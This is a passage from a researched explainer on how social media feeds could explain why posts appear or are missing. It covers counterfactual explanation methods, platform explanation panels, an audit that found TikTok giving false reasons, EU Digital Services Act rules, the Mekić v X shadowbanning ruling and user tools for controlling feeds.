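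To see how much CLXR-joint relied on such items, the researchers trained a version on profiles without the most popular 15% of items. On MovieLens, coverage fell from about 80% to 56% with matrix factorization and from just over 90% to 81% with the autoencoder. On a Yahoo music ratings dataset, it fell from more than 80% to around 25% with both models. The remaining explanations were about as long as before. A large share of the successes therefore depended on popular items, including most of those on Yahoo.

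Nobody has yet tested CLXR's explanations on users, though Varasteh and colleagues plan to. CLXR is also untested on items outside the top ten, which feed users would often ask about. The gap in scores between first and fortieth place is usually larger than the gaps within the top ten, so reversing the order would probably take more removals.

### Comparing what the items are like

A comparison can refer to the items' qualities instead of the user's past. Yu and Hu (2025), in *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations*, use product reviews to estimate how much each user cares about qualities such as comfort, and how well each product rates on them. The recommender uses these estimates as input.

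The paper's example has three pairs of headphones. The weights, A's scores and both totals in the table come from the paper, but B's separate scores are invented to fit its total.

| Quality | How much the user cares | Headphone A | Headphone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 4 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| Comfort | 5 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Price | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Weighted total | | 42 | 40 |

A has the worst battery of the three, so battery can't be why it ranks first, even though it contributes the most points to A's score (4 × 4.5 = 18). An older kind of counterfactual explanation gives the smallest reduction that would move A out of first place. Here, that is lowering comfort from 3 to 2.5, which brings A's score down to 39.5. But B is more comfortable than A, so comfort can't be why A beats B.

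Yu and Hu swap two products' scores on one quality and check whether their order changes. Swapping the price scores gives Headphone A 37.5 and Headphone B 44.5, which puts B ahead, so price explains why A ranks above B. Swapping the battery or comfort scores increases A's lead. In the comparison with Headphone C, comfort explains the order.

Trying every combination of swaps would take too long when there are many qualities, so the software gives each quality a swap value from 0 (scores unchanged) to 1 (scores fully exchanged). It then adjusts all the values gradually to look for the smallest total that reverses the order, and reports any quality whose value ends up above 0.5.

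On Amazon reviews of electronics, CDs and films, the qualities it named were necessary for the recommendation 73% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% to 53% for the older method. Only about 9% of them matched the qualities in users' own reviews. That is far better than guessing among hundreds of qualities, but it means that most of the qualities that moved the score were not ones users wrote about.

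The software also combines comparisons with several products into one explanation, which brings back some of the ambiguity that the swap removes. A buyer deciding between A and B would read that A is on the list for its price and comfort, even though B is more comfortable. The comparison with a product near the bottom of the list is also the easiest to explain and the least likely to interest buyers.

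This method needs a recommender whose inputs people can understand. A feed like X's has no "comfort" score to swap, but a platform could still swap the predictions that go into the final score.

In the invented example from the start, the axe video beats Daniel's photos by 0.45 to 0.40. Swapping their predicted chances of a reply reverses the order, giving the photos 0.70 and the video 0.15. Swapping the chances of a like or of a report leaves the video ahead, so the difference in predicted replies explains why the video ranks higher. If Ruth asked why the platform expected her to reply to the video, the answer would have to come from the history the network learned from. A method such as CLXR could search that history for the actions that raised the video's chance of a reply more than the photos'.

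## What do platforms say about why a post appeared, and is it accurate?

Most large platforms tell users a little about why a post appeared, usually in a sentence or two behind a menu. These explanations are far simpler than the ones researchers compute, and people outside the company can't easily check whether they are true.

### What users can find in the apps

Facebook added a panel called "Why am I seeing this post?" in 2019. *Why Am I Seeing This?* (Sethuraman, 2019) called it the first time Facebook had built information about ranking into the app itself. TikTok introduced "Why this video" at the end of 2022, and *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (TikTok, 2022) promised more detail over time. *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (Clegg, 2023) announced that Meta would extend its panel to reels (short videos) and Explore (Instagram's page of suggestions).

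Instagram has since added "Your Algorithm," an editable, AI-generated summary of the topics behind a person's recommendations. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced it for Reels in the United States, and since June 2026 it has covered the whole app worldwide, in English. YouTube's *Giving you more control over your Homepage and Up Next videos* (2019) announced a small box under some videos from unfamiliar channels that explains why the video was suggested. X's help pages, such as *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, describe how it ranks posts in general.

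| Feature | Where users find it | Reasons it can give | Questions it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, "Why am I seeing this post?" | Menu in the corner of a post | You know the author, joined the group or follow the Page; how often you interact with them and with this type of post; how popular the posts are | Why (partly), input, control |
| Facebook and Instagram, "Why am I seeing this?" | On an individual reel | Past activity that may have influenced the prediction | Why (partly), input |
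| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | Icon at the top of Reels or Explore, and labels on some recommended posts | A topic, as in "From Running" | Why (partly), input, how to, control |
| TikTok, "Why this video" | Question mark in the share panel | What you watched, liked, shared, searched for or commented on; accounts you follow or might like; what is new or popular in your region | Why (partly), input |
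| YouTube, box under a video | Homepage and "Up Next" list | Viewers with similar interests liked and watched it | Why (partly) |
| X, help pages | Help site; an icon on featured events | None for ordinary posts; for events, why X thinks you'll be interested | How, input; why for events only |

Several of these descriptions date from the feature's launch, so the wording on people's screens may have changed. Meta updated *User Control*, its long list of ways to adjust a feed, in March 2026, and the list doesn't mention "Why am I seeing this post?" The panels and labels are attached to items already on the screen, so people can't use them to find out why a post didn't appear.

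Suppose Daniel's photos appear the next morning and Ruth opens the Facebook panel. She learns that she and Daniel are friends, which is a fact about this post. The rest of the panel covers what "generally" has the most influence on the order of posts, with examples from her own activity. That is closer to a "how" answer, and she can't tell from it whether her fondness for photos affected this post's position.

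Instagram's labels are more specific. "From Running" identifies the interest that led to the recommendation, but not the actions that made Instagram infer that interest. A user can also try a crude version of the removal test by deleting "running" from the list and watching whether such posts stop appearing, although a feed changes from day to day anyway. Instagram's announcement gives no measure of how closely the AI-generated summary matches what the recommender uses. Such a measure would be useful because the language models' summaries of film histories in Cahlik and colleagues' experiment were a poor match for what the recommender used.

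### The general descriptions

Meta's most detailed accounts are its system cards, which describe how each feed works in language meant for people without technical training. Meta released 22 of them in 2023.

Ruth can find good answers to some of her questions in the cards. She wondered whether Facebook records which posts she slows down for, and Meta lists the average time spent on each post among its signals. Another signal is how many times a user has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past seven days. If Ruth hurried past several of Daniel's posts that week, that could be one reason his photos rank low. But the card only shows that Facebook counts these quick scrolls. To know whether they affected Daniel's ranking, she would need to see her own count and its effect on the score.

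Some entries are less helpful, such as the signal described as "an embedding to represent the viewer," meaning a list of numbers that a model has learned about her. That description may be accurate, but nobody could use it to predict anything.

Other entries are confusing even for a reader who knows the terms. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists the signals used to predict how likely someone is to turn on a video's sound, and one of them is "whether you turn the sound on while watching." The system can't know this before it shows the video. Meta may mean earlier videos, or the data it used to train the model, but the card doesn't make that clear. The card also says that the system first narrows the posts to about 700 and then scores about 500, but it doesn't explain what happens to the other 200.

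YouTube is clearer about what matters most. Its homepage relies mainly on a person's watch history, while suggestions for what to play next rely mainly on the current video. Viewers who dislike their homepage therefore know to start with their watch history, which they can delete or turn off. They still don't know which of the hundreds of videos they have watched led to a particular suggestion.

### Ads, and reasons that leave things out

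Facebook has explained individual ads since 2014 and individual posts since 2019. Its "Why am I seeing this ad?" panel could show how basic demographic details, interests and website visits contributed to someone seeing an ad. In 2019 the panel also began to cover ads targeted using a list of emails or phone numbers, and to show when the advertiser uploaded the list.

The reasons for an ad are easier to state than the reasons for a post's rank, because an advertiser chooses an audience by setting conditions that people can read. They can still be incomplete. A writer for HotHardware opened the panel on a Harley-Davidson ad and learned that the company wanted to reach people who liked its Page. The panel also included a warning that there might be other reasons. HotHardware's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Tool Finally Explains* points out that the stated reason was obvious and not much help.

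Suppose Harley-Davidson had also asked for people over 40 who live near a dealer. An explanation citing only the liked Page would still be true, but it wouldn't explain why this user saw the ad and a 25-year-old who liked the same Page didn't. It would also omit age, the condition people might object to most. Some would mind an advertiser using their age, though few would mind it using a Page they had chosen to like.

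The British consumer group Which? found that Facebook temporarily blocked people who opened the panel explaining an ad roughly 10 to 15 times in about five minutes. The group worried that the block would catch ordinary users curious about how advertisers profile them. It would also hinder anyone trying to check the explanations in bulk.

### Reasons that were false

*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) found that some of TikTok's explanations were wrong, not just incomplete. The study used sock puppets, which are accounts that software operates as if they belonged to ordinary users, so the researchers knew everything each account had done. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), some of the accounts didn't engage with the videos, while others liked them, shared them or followed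 people.

The software collected the videos TikTok recommended to each account and any explanations TikTok gave. Mousavi and colleagues then compared each explanation with what the account had done and with the information attached to the video.

Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country," always appeared in TikTok's explanations. Such a reason may be true, but if it appears with every video, it can't explain why TikTok picked one over another.

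Many of the personal reasons didn't match the accounts' behavior. In the clearest case, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. That figure covers only one false reason given to one account, so it isn't the overall share of TikTok's explanations that were false. The account may have received other false reasons too, and if some videos came without an explanation, this reason appeared in more than 34% of the explanations the account received.

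Social Media Today noted at the launch of TikTok's panel that the reasons for a recommendation "may include" the ones on the screen. That wording allows for the possibility that a person's comments didn't affect the recommendation, but the panel is still wrong when it cites comments the person never made.

The audit can't show how the error arose. TikTok's software may print the same stock sentence for a whole group of signals. TikTok's announcement groups watching, liking, sharing, commenting and searching as "user interactions." If the recommender had responded to what the account watched, a carelessly written template might have cited comments instead.

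Most users would have trouble noticing an inaccurate explanation, whatever its cause. Ruth often comments on strangers' videos. If she used TikTok and saw "You commented on similar videos" under every third video, she would have no reason to doubt it. If she wanted fewer such videos, she might stop commenting, which would have no effect if her comments hadn't influenced the recommendations.

This method also misses many errors, because comparing a reason with an account's behavior can prove the reason false, as it did here, but can't prove it true. If an account that has liked a hundred cooking videos is given the reason "You liked similar videos", the reason fits its behavior, but only the removal test could show whether the likes led to the recommendation.

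Some evidence also suggests that many recommendations have no personal reason to report. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analyzed viewing records donated by 347 TikTok users. They looked for connections between each video and the person's earlier behavior, such as a hashtag shared with a video the person had liked. They found that TikTok drew on the person's interests for 30% to 50% of each person's first thousand videos. They classed the rest as exploration, in which the recommender shows a video to test whether the person likes it.

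The labels are rough, since a shared hashtag can be a coincidence and TikTok may use connections that hashtags don't reveal. But if the estimate is roughly right, the accurate explanation for many videos would be that TikTok was testing whether the user would like them. TikTok didn't include that among the reasons it listed when it launched the panel.

### How long an audit stays true

Mousavi and colleagues published their audit in May 2024, and TikTok may have changed its explanations since. Mosnar and colleagues give good reason to expect such findings to go out of date. They spent about nine person-months over five months trying to reproduce earlier sock-puppet studies of what drives TikTok's recommendations.

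In January and February 2025, researchers ran pairs of accounts at the same time. One account in each pair was a control, and the other differed in some respect, such as its location or whether it liked certain videos. Each account went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The researchers then measured how much the two feeds differed, compared with the normal differences between two accounts that behaved identically.

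The results had changed a good deal. Following people had the strongest effect on later recommendations in one of the original studies, but watching videos had the strongest effect in the new one. That effect grew when an account watched a video for longer or more than once. Mosnar and colleagues conclude that one-off audit findings often hold only in the short term.

Part of the difference may come from the methods rather than TikTok. Data that the team requested about their accounts under EU privacy law suggested that the recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some of the tests. The follow button didn't seem to work on TikTok's website, even for accounts that weren't bots. Measuring the results another way could also lead to completely different findings.

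Some of the obstacles were mundane. KInIT, the institute where the team works, explains in *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* that a bot programmed to click a button labeled "Allow All" gets stuck when the label changes to "Accept."

These problems affect some of the explanation audit's results more than others. If an account pressed "follow" and TikTok never registered it, a researcher might wrongly expect explanations to mention the follow. The result about comments is safer because it depends on something the account never did. Mosnar and colleagues borrowed some of the audit's measures but studied what drives recommendations, not whether the explanations are true, so their study doesn't show whether the 34% has changed.

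Ranking systems also change much faster than researchers publish. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who read the company's code releases, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click grew from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 55.72 in December. If that is right, an explanation of how X weighs its predictions could be correct in August and out of date by December, so explanations would need regular checks.

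### What users make of these explanations

In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to rate explanations on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X for clarity, understandability, trust, satisfaction, skepticism and actionability (whether they could act on the information). Participants responded to vignettes (short descriptions of a situation), not to posts in their own feeds.

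Participants who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations more favorably. This knowledge mattered more than an explanation's platform or style. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work.

Alam and colleagues conclude that better design can't solve the problem alone, because users need enough knowledge to interpret what they read. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only modestly. It compared existing platforms' approaches, and if those are all rather vague, small differences between them don't show what a much more specific explanation would do. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign knowledge of algorithms, so knowledgeable participants may have differed in other ways. Some of them may have filled in the gaps themselves, since "Based on your activity" is more informative to someone who already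 knows that watch time counts.

People were both satisfied and skeptical, which the researchers find paradoxical. But it seems fairly sensible to approve of a short explanation and still suspect that it leaves things out, particularly when the panel includes a warning that there may be other reasons. The participants couldn't judge whether the stated reason was true, because they were reading vignettes about imaginary users. If the explanation said a user had "commented on similar videos", they had no way to know whether the user really had.

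### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing the parameters. If there are several ways to order the feed, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself.

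The article also requires the parameters to "explain why certain information is suggested" to the user. But the parameters belong in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everybody, so the explanation can only cover how the system works in general, not why a particular post appeared. The law firm Freshfields notes that platforms also don't have to provide information on every parameter they use.

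A list of the main ranking factors therefore doesn't explain why a particular post appeared. Ruth could read that Facebook considers comments, shares and viewing time, and still not know which of them put the axe video first. Even the exact formula wouldn't tell her, because only the platform has the predictions that go into it.

Guidance for children's services asks for more. The EU's Better Internet for Kids site advises that recommenders should explain why they suggested something and how users can change it. (The DSA deals separately with reasons for demoting someone's own posts, which the next section covers.)

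The main cases under Article 27 have been about users' ability to choose a feed, not about explanations of why posts appear. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta for making it too hard to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling, or personalized using data about the user. According to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), a statement by Bits of Freedom and other groups that had complained about Meta, the Dutch courts ruled against Meta, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in March 2026. Meta then changed its apps only in the Netherlands.

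Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two formal investigations into Meta on May 5, 2026. Its *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) explains that one concerns whether users can easily choose and change their type of feed, under Article 27(3), and the other whether the apps' design manipulates them out of doing so, under Article 25. The regulator can fine a platform up to 6% of its turnover. Meta denies breaking the law and told the press that it had offered a feed without profiling since 2023, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*.

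The European Commission has also been looking at recommenders, mostly under other articles of the Digital Services Act. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists an investigation of TikTok's recommender systems as still open in the winter of 2025–26. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design in 2026 and is treating such design as a systemic risk under Articles 34 and 35. None of the cases against Meta would settle whether an explanation such as "You commented on similar videos" has to be true.

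### Why the explanations are so short

Companies have some good reasons for leaving things out of their explanations. Meta worries that people would game the signals it uses to spot problematic posts, which is a fair reason to withhold those signals. The argument is much weaker for the ordinary ranking of friends' posts, because Meta says it has already published the categories that cover the vast majority of the signals it uses there. Telling Ruth that a woodworking clip led to the axe video would reveal little that a spammer could use.

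People do seem to exploit what they know about ranking, though. Mick reports that X has labels for posts that fish for replies, and that X's description says predicted replies don't count toward the ranking of a post with that label. If so, a platform can stop rewarding the trick instead of keeping its ranking secret.

Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave a different reason in an interview for Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed*. He said the interaction between people and the ranking system is "invisible to the naked eye" and hard to explain to a layperson, so people fill the gap with their worst suspicions. This is a reason to write explanations simply and let people open more detail, but not to make them vague, because vague explanations leave those suspicions in place.

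A company could also object that detailed reasons would give away trade secrets. A single explanation reveals very little about a model, but a competitor who collected millions might learn something useful. Platforms could respond by letting outsiders check the explanations in private. As Freshfields notes, the DSA already requires the largest platforms to give regulators and approved researchers access to data and to undergo a yearly independent audit. An auditor could sample explanations, compare them with the ranking records and publish only the error rate.

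Other users' privacy is a stronger objection, but the platform can usually protect it by mentioning only what Ruth herself did and saying that other factors also contributed.

These are all reasons to say less, but they don't excuse saying something false. When someone has only watched similar videos, the accurate "You watched similar videos" is as short as the false "You commented on similar videos" and reveals no more about how TikTok works or what anyone else did.

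## What can users learn about posts that did not appear, and can they change it?

Platforms attach their "why" features to posts that are already on the screen, so Ruth can't use them to find out what happened to Daniel's photos. Daniel has heard from only a few friends about the baby and wonders whether the others saw his post. A platform can't always give them the same information, because Ruth is asking about one feed and Daniel is asking about the feeds of everyone he knows.

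### What a reader and an author could each find out

| What happened to the photos | What Facebook could tell Ruth | What Facebook could tell Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| They were never a candidate, because Daniel's list left Ruth out | "There are no new posts by Daniel that you can see" | Which audience he chose |
| One of Ruth's settings filtered them out | Which setting, such as a muted word | At most, a total for all his friends |
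| Facebook demoted them under a rule | Perhaps that a rule lowered the post | Which rule, what effect it had and how to appeal |
| They scored too low | How far down they were, and which of her own actions counted | How many friends had the post too far down to see it |

Privacy explains most of the differences. Facebook shouldn't tell Daniel that Ruth muted a word he used, or tell Ruth that a model misclassified his bath photograph as nudity. A count of the friends whose settings hid his post protects Ruth only if Daniel has many friends. If he has three, "one friend's settings hid this post" nearly identifies her.

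Daniel could still learn a lot from totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 120 of his friends opened Facebook that day. Settings hid the photos from 10 of them, another 80 stopped scrolling too soon, and 30 saw the photos. If Facebook had demoted the post, it could rerun the rankings without the demotion, much as the removal test reruns a recommender without some of a user's actions. If 70 friends would then have seen the photos, the demotion kept 40 friends from seeing them. If only 32 would have, the post was mostly outranked by other posts even without the demotion, and winning an appeal would hardly help.

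### Suspicions of shadowbanning

Without such figures, authors have to guess, and many suspect the platform of secretly holding their posts back. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* defines this practice, often called shadowbanning, as content moderation sanctions that the people affected can't detect. Authors can see when a platform has deleted a post or suspended an account, but not where their posts rank in other people's feeds.

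Some creators believe that platforms single out people like them. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites Harris and colleagues' 2023 paper on Black creators' experiences, whose title quotes "Honestly, I Think TikTok has a Vendetta Against Black Creators." Such research is good evidence of what creators believe and why they distrust a platform, but it can't establish what the ranking system did to any one post.

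Platforms admit that they demote posts. Meta says so in its public descriptions, and X told one user that its automated systems may restrict the reach of posts they associate with child sexual exploitation, according to a ruling by the Amsterdam District Court (2024). So authors are right that hidden demotion happens, but they can't easily tell whether it happened to them, because most posts with low reach may have an ordinary explanation.

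Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a platform demotes 1% of posts. Of those, 90% get low reach, but so do 30% of the posts it leaves alone. The chance that a post with low reach was demoted is then:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.009 / 0.306 ≈ 3%

Low reach triples the probability of demotion, from 1% to 3%, so an author who suspects it is still very likely to be wrong. Authors who post about subjects that the platform demotes more often have better grounds for suspicion. A tool that shows people the labels that might limit their reach, like the one X released in August 2026, is more useful than this reasoning.

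### Identical posts with different reach

Complaints about reach are hard to judge partly because posts differ. Daniel's photos may have done badly because people found them dull. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, avoided this problem by comparing posts with identical text.

The researchers studied Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a ranking algorithm, called a custom feed, for others to use. Bluesky has roughly 40,000 custom feeds. From February to April 2026, the researchers recorded the top 50 posts in public custom feeds about every ten minutes, and kept 297,093 complete lists from 1,366 feeds. They then looked for identical text posted by different authors within two hours of each other, and found 64,853 matched sets in 250 feeds. Most of the text was news and sports headlines, fan hashtags or greetings.

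In 33% of the sets, one copy was on the list and another was missing. In 6.8%, one copy was in the top ten while another was missing.

To look for reasons, Wang and Singhal gave each copy an exposure score of 1 divided by its rank, or 0 if it wasn't on the list. They compared copies only within a set, so the text, the feed and the moment were the same. If the researchers had no record of the feed showing an author before, that author's copy scored 0.061 lower on average, which is about the score of a post in 16th place (1/16 ≈ 0.063). Authors with more past exposure on a feed tended to get more exposure for the same text.

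The researchers also compared new authors directly with authors the feed had shown before. The new author's copy ranked better in only 16% of 6,768 sets. Even in the 746 sets where the new author had more followers, the new author's copy ranked lower 74% of the time. None of 304 differences in media and post type, such as whether a post had an image, had a statistically significant association with exposure.

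The pattern is strong, and it held when the researchers left out any one feed, but an author can't use it to determine why a particular post is missing. Wang and Singhal couldn't see inside most of the algorithms, so something else may explain both past and present exposure. For example, a custom feed about astronomy might accept posts only from a list of astronomers. Those on the list would have appeared before and would appear again, while other authors would have no past appearances and would still be left out. The list would cause both results, and past appearances wouldn't get an unlisted author in.

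The comparison also can't show whether a missing post scored low or was never a candidate. The researchers checked that each copy was recent enough to be a candidate, but the feed may still not have considered it. An author counted as "new" if they hadn't appeared since the recording began, so some new authors may have appeared regularly in January.

New authors won 16% of the comparisons, so being new can't fully explain any one loss, even if past exposure causes present exposure on average. To find out whether being new mattered for a particular post, the feed's operator would have to change the author's history, keep everything else the same and rank the posts again. Wang and Singhal suggest that operators apply the method to their own logs, which would at least show whether their feed has the same gap.

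### When the law requires a reason

In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter reproduces, requires platforms to give a post's author a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict the post because they consider it illegal or against their terms. The article covers removing, blocking access to and demoting posts, as well as restricting payments and accounts.

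In the statement, the platform must say what it did and, if appropriate, where and for how long the restriction applies. It must also give the facts behind the decision, the law or term the post allegedly broke, and the ways to challenge the decision. If software found the post or made the decision, the platform must say so.

This is far more than Article 27 gives readers, who get only a general description of the ranking. But Article 17 covers only restrictions that a platform imposes because it thinks a post is illegal or breaks its terms. If Daniel's photos merely scored low, the platform doesn't owe him an explanation. Ruth doesn't get one in either case, because the platform's duty is to the person whose post it restricted.

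The boundary is hard to apply. X's formula subtracts points from a post when the network predicts that people will report it. Suppose one post loses half its audience because of that prediction, and another loses half because a model classified it as breaking a rule. Only the second author is clearly entitled to a reason, even though the loss is the same. A platform that wanted to avoid explaining itself would therefore have some incentive to describe its demotions as predictions about what people like.

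### A restricted account in Amsterdam

The 2024 Amsterdam ruling shows how Article 17 works when it clearly applies. The user in the case was Danny Mekić, a legal academic with over 20,000 followers on X. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadowbanning case*, calls the ruling the first he knows of on shadowbanning under this article.

In October 2023, Mekić posted about criticism of an EU proposal against child sexual abuse material. X's software wrongly linked the post to child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. The account stopped appearing as an autocomplete suggestion, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who didn't follow him no longer saw them in their timelines. X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he found out on October 13 when other users noticed that they couldn't find him.

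X later relied on three messages as its explanation:

- **October 15, 2023:** an automatic reply saying that a specialist would review his request and might get back to him.
- **November 14, 2023:** a general account of how X restricts posts associated with child sexual exploitation. Mekić said he never received it.
- **January 12, 2024:** a letter from X's lawyers that identified the post, and said that it hadn't broken the rules and that X had lifted the restriction.

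The court found that none of them met the requirements. The first contained no reasons. The second would have been too general even if it had arrived. The January letter came closest, but it omitted the extent of the restriction and how to challenge it. X argued that it had restricted an account, not a specific post, but the court replied that restricting an account restricts every post in it. The court also rejected the platform's size as an excuse, because the law requires more of large platforms.

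Mekić won only part of his case. The Amsterdam District Court concluded that X had breached Article 17, but refused to issue a formal declaration because he now knew the reasons and hadn't claimed any harm from the breach. It refused to order a new statement for much the same reason. Leerssen's summary overstates his success by saying the court granted every claim but one. He did win a declaration that X had broken its contract with him, an order for X to provide a proper point of contact, his costs, and $1.87 in damages, which is about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription.

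A platform may therefore avoid a court order to explain itself even if it explains only after a user sues. This gives it little reason to explain sooner, and few people would go to court over six days of reduced reach.

Mekić also had an advantage over Daniel, because anyone could search for his name on X and see that he was missing. Leerssen points out that a demotion in a feed is much harder to prove, because the post is still there, only lower. Authors whose posts are demoted probably need a regulator or auditor with access to the platform's records.

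Leerssen also considers the objection that explaining every restriction would be expensive and help spammers get around the rules. He thinks this concern is mostly theoretical because large platforms seemed to be complying poorly in 2024.

### Asking for the records instead

In a parallel case, Mekić also used data protection law, which gives people in the EU a right to see the personal data that companies hold about them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision and disclose his "reputation scores," his labels and the notes in Guano, an internal system that tracks moderation actions on an account. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply.

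X handed over the notes with large parts blacked out, arguing that they contained trade secrets. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the appeal judges read the full notes and considered X's objections one by one. The judges rejected most of the objections because X had described general risks without showing how disclosing these specific labels to this user would help anyone evade its systems. X could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions. From those times, people who run bots might have learned how quickly X's defenses respond.

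This approach may reach further than Article 17, because a right to personal data doesn't depend on whether the platform thinks someone broke a rule. An author might obtain a reputation score that lowered the ranking of all their posts, even if the platform never demoted a specific one. But the score alone wouldn't explain why a post didn't appear, because the author would still have to find out whether it affected that post. In this case, about two and a half years passed between the first request and the appeal ruling.

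### Can a user act on the answer?

Ruth can unmute a word, but only Daniel can appeal against a demotion. If the photos scored low, Ruth could switch to a feed that doesn't use her profile. Switching became easier in the Netherlands in January 2026, after the ruling against Meta described in DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026).

A control also has to work as labeled. Kaplan and colleagues tested skipping videos and marking them "Not interested" as two ways to reject a topic on TikTok. Users may not know about the "Not interested" option, since they have to open the share menu or press and hold on a video to find it.

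The researchers ran TikTok's mobile app on simulated phones. To make fair comparisons, they recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. This gave them clones with the same viewing history. In a check with four clones, TikTok offered them about as many cooking videos as it offered the original. The researchers could then treat the clones differently and see what changed, a "what if" experiment that ordinary users cannot run.

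They did this five times for each of three topics. First, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 videos about it. It then went through 200 videos in its main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Next, clones of that account went through another 200 videos, either skipping everything or marking videos on the topic "Not interested." In the last phase, half the clones carried on as before, while the other half went back to watching videos on the topic instead.

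| Topic | Share of feed without personalization | Share after showing interest | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Skipping and "Not interested" both reduced a topic's share of the feed while the accounts kept using them. In an initial test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that used "Not interested." The 4.75% share wasn't significantly different from that of an account that had never shown any interest in cooking. Across the 15 main runs, "Not interested" reduced the topic more than skipping did in 10, and the other five showed no significant difference.

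Kaplan and colleagues counted an unwanted topic as having returned if an account that changed its behavior got significantly more of it than a clone that kept objecting. The accounts that changed had also started watching the videos again, so the experiment can't show what happens to someone who presses "Not interested" for a while, then stops and never watches the topic. It is reasonable for a feed to respond when people change their minds, but someone trying to avoid betting videos could undo a lot of effort by watching a few in weak moments.

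The accounts also behaved more consistently than people do. They had one interest, never liked or shared anything, and objected to every video they recognized as being on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't contradict users who found the button useless, because an effect can be statistically significant and still be smaller than users hoped.

None of this would help Ruth much with Daniel's photos. "Not interested" might remove some axe videos, but the photos might not replace them.

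### Feeds that follow written preferences

Another approach is to let people write down what they want. This could help because what people watch is an unreliable guide to it. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 young adults who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. (They chose people with this gap, so the study doesn't show how common it is.)

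*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes Bluesky feeds from written descriptions. A language model turns a description into a list of sources and a set of preferences, which the user can edit. The software collects recent posts from those sources, and a language model scores each one from 0 to 10 against the preferences. Posts that match a "never show" preference get 0, and the software removes them. It orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, using weights the user chooses.

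Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried it for a median of 11 days and made 36 feeds. Fifteen of these included instructions to remove or reduce something, such as politics or outrage. One participant, who had failed to keep politics out by muting 30 keywords, was pleased to get people's research posts without their political ones. Another was glad to be able to press "like" without worrying about how that would affect the feed.

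The drawback was the effort involved. One participant wanted more control but said, "I also want to continue to be lazy." Four people worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five settled for something close to their first attempt. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either stopped using it or made a different one.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension meant to reduce that effort on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users write topics they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension occasionally asks them questions as they scroll, such as whether a video fits a preference. It removes videos that match an "avoid" preference. If too few wanted videos appear, it watches and likes some of that kind in a background tab on the user's behalf, so that YouTube will recommend more. It can also insert videos directly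 into the feed.

In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version without the questions and continuous adjustments.

| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos on wanted topics | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on wanted topics | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The two versions did not differ significantly on topics people wanted to avoid, which isn't surprising, since both filtered those out. Compass also inserted 107 videos itself, which may account for some of its advantage. The researchers call the results suggestive because there were so few participants. But the first row of figures fits a familiar pattern in which people rarely use controls they have to leave the feed to find, and one person with the simpler version forgot it existed.

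### Does a written rule make "why not" easier to answer?

It should, because each step of a system like Bonsai can give a reason in terms that the user has already seen. If Ruth had made a Bonsai feed and Daniel posted his photos on Bluesky, the possible answers would include these:

| Step | Why the photos are missing or low |
|---|---|
| Collecting posts | "Daniel's account isn't one of your sources." |
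| Scoring against preferences | "The post matched 'never show politics.'" |
| Ordering | "You chose to put popular posts first, and this one is less popular." |

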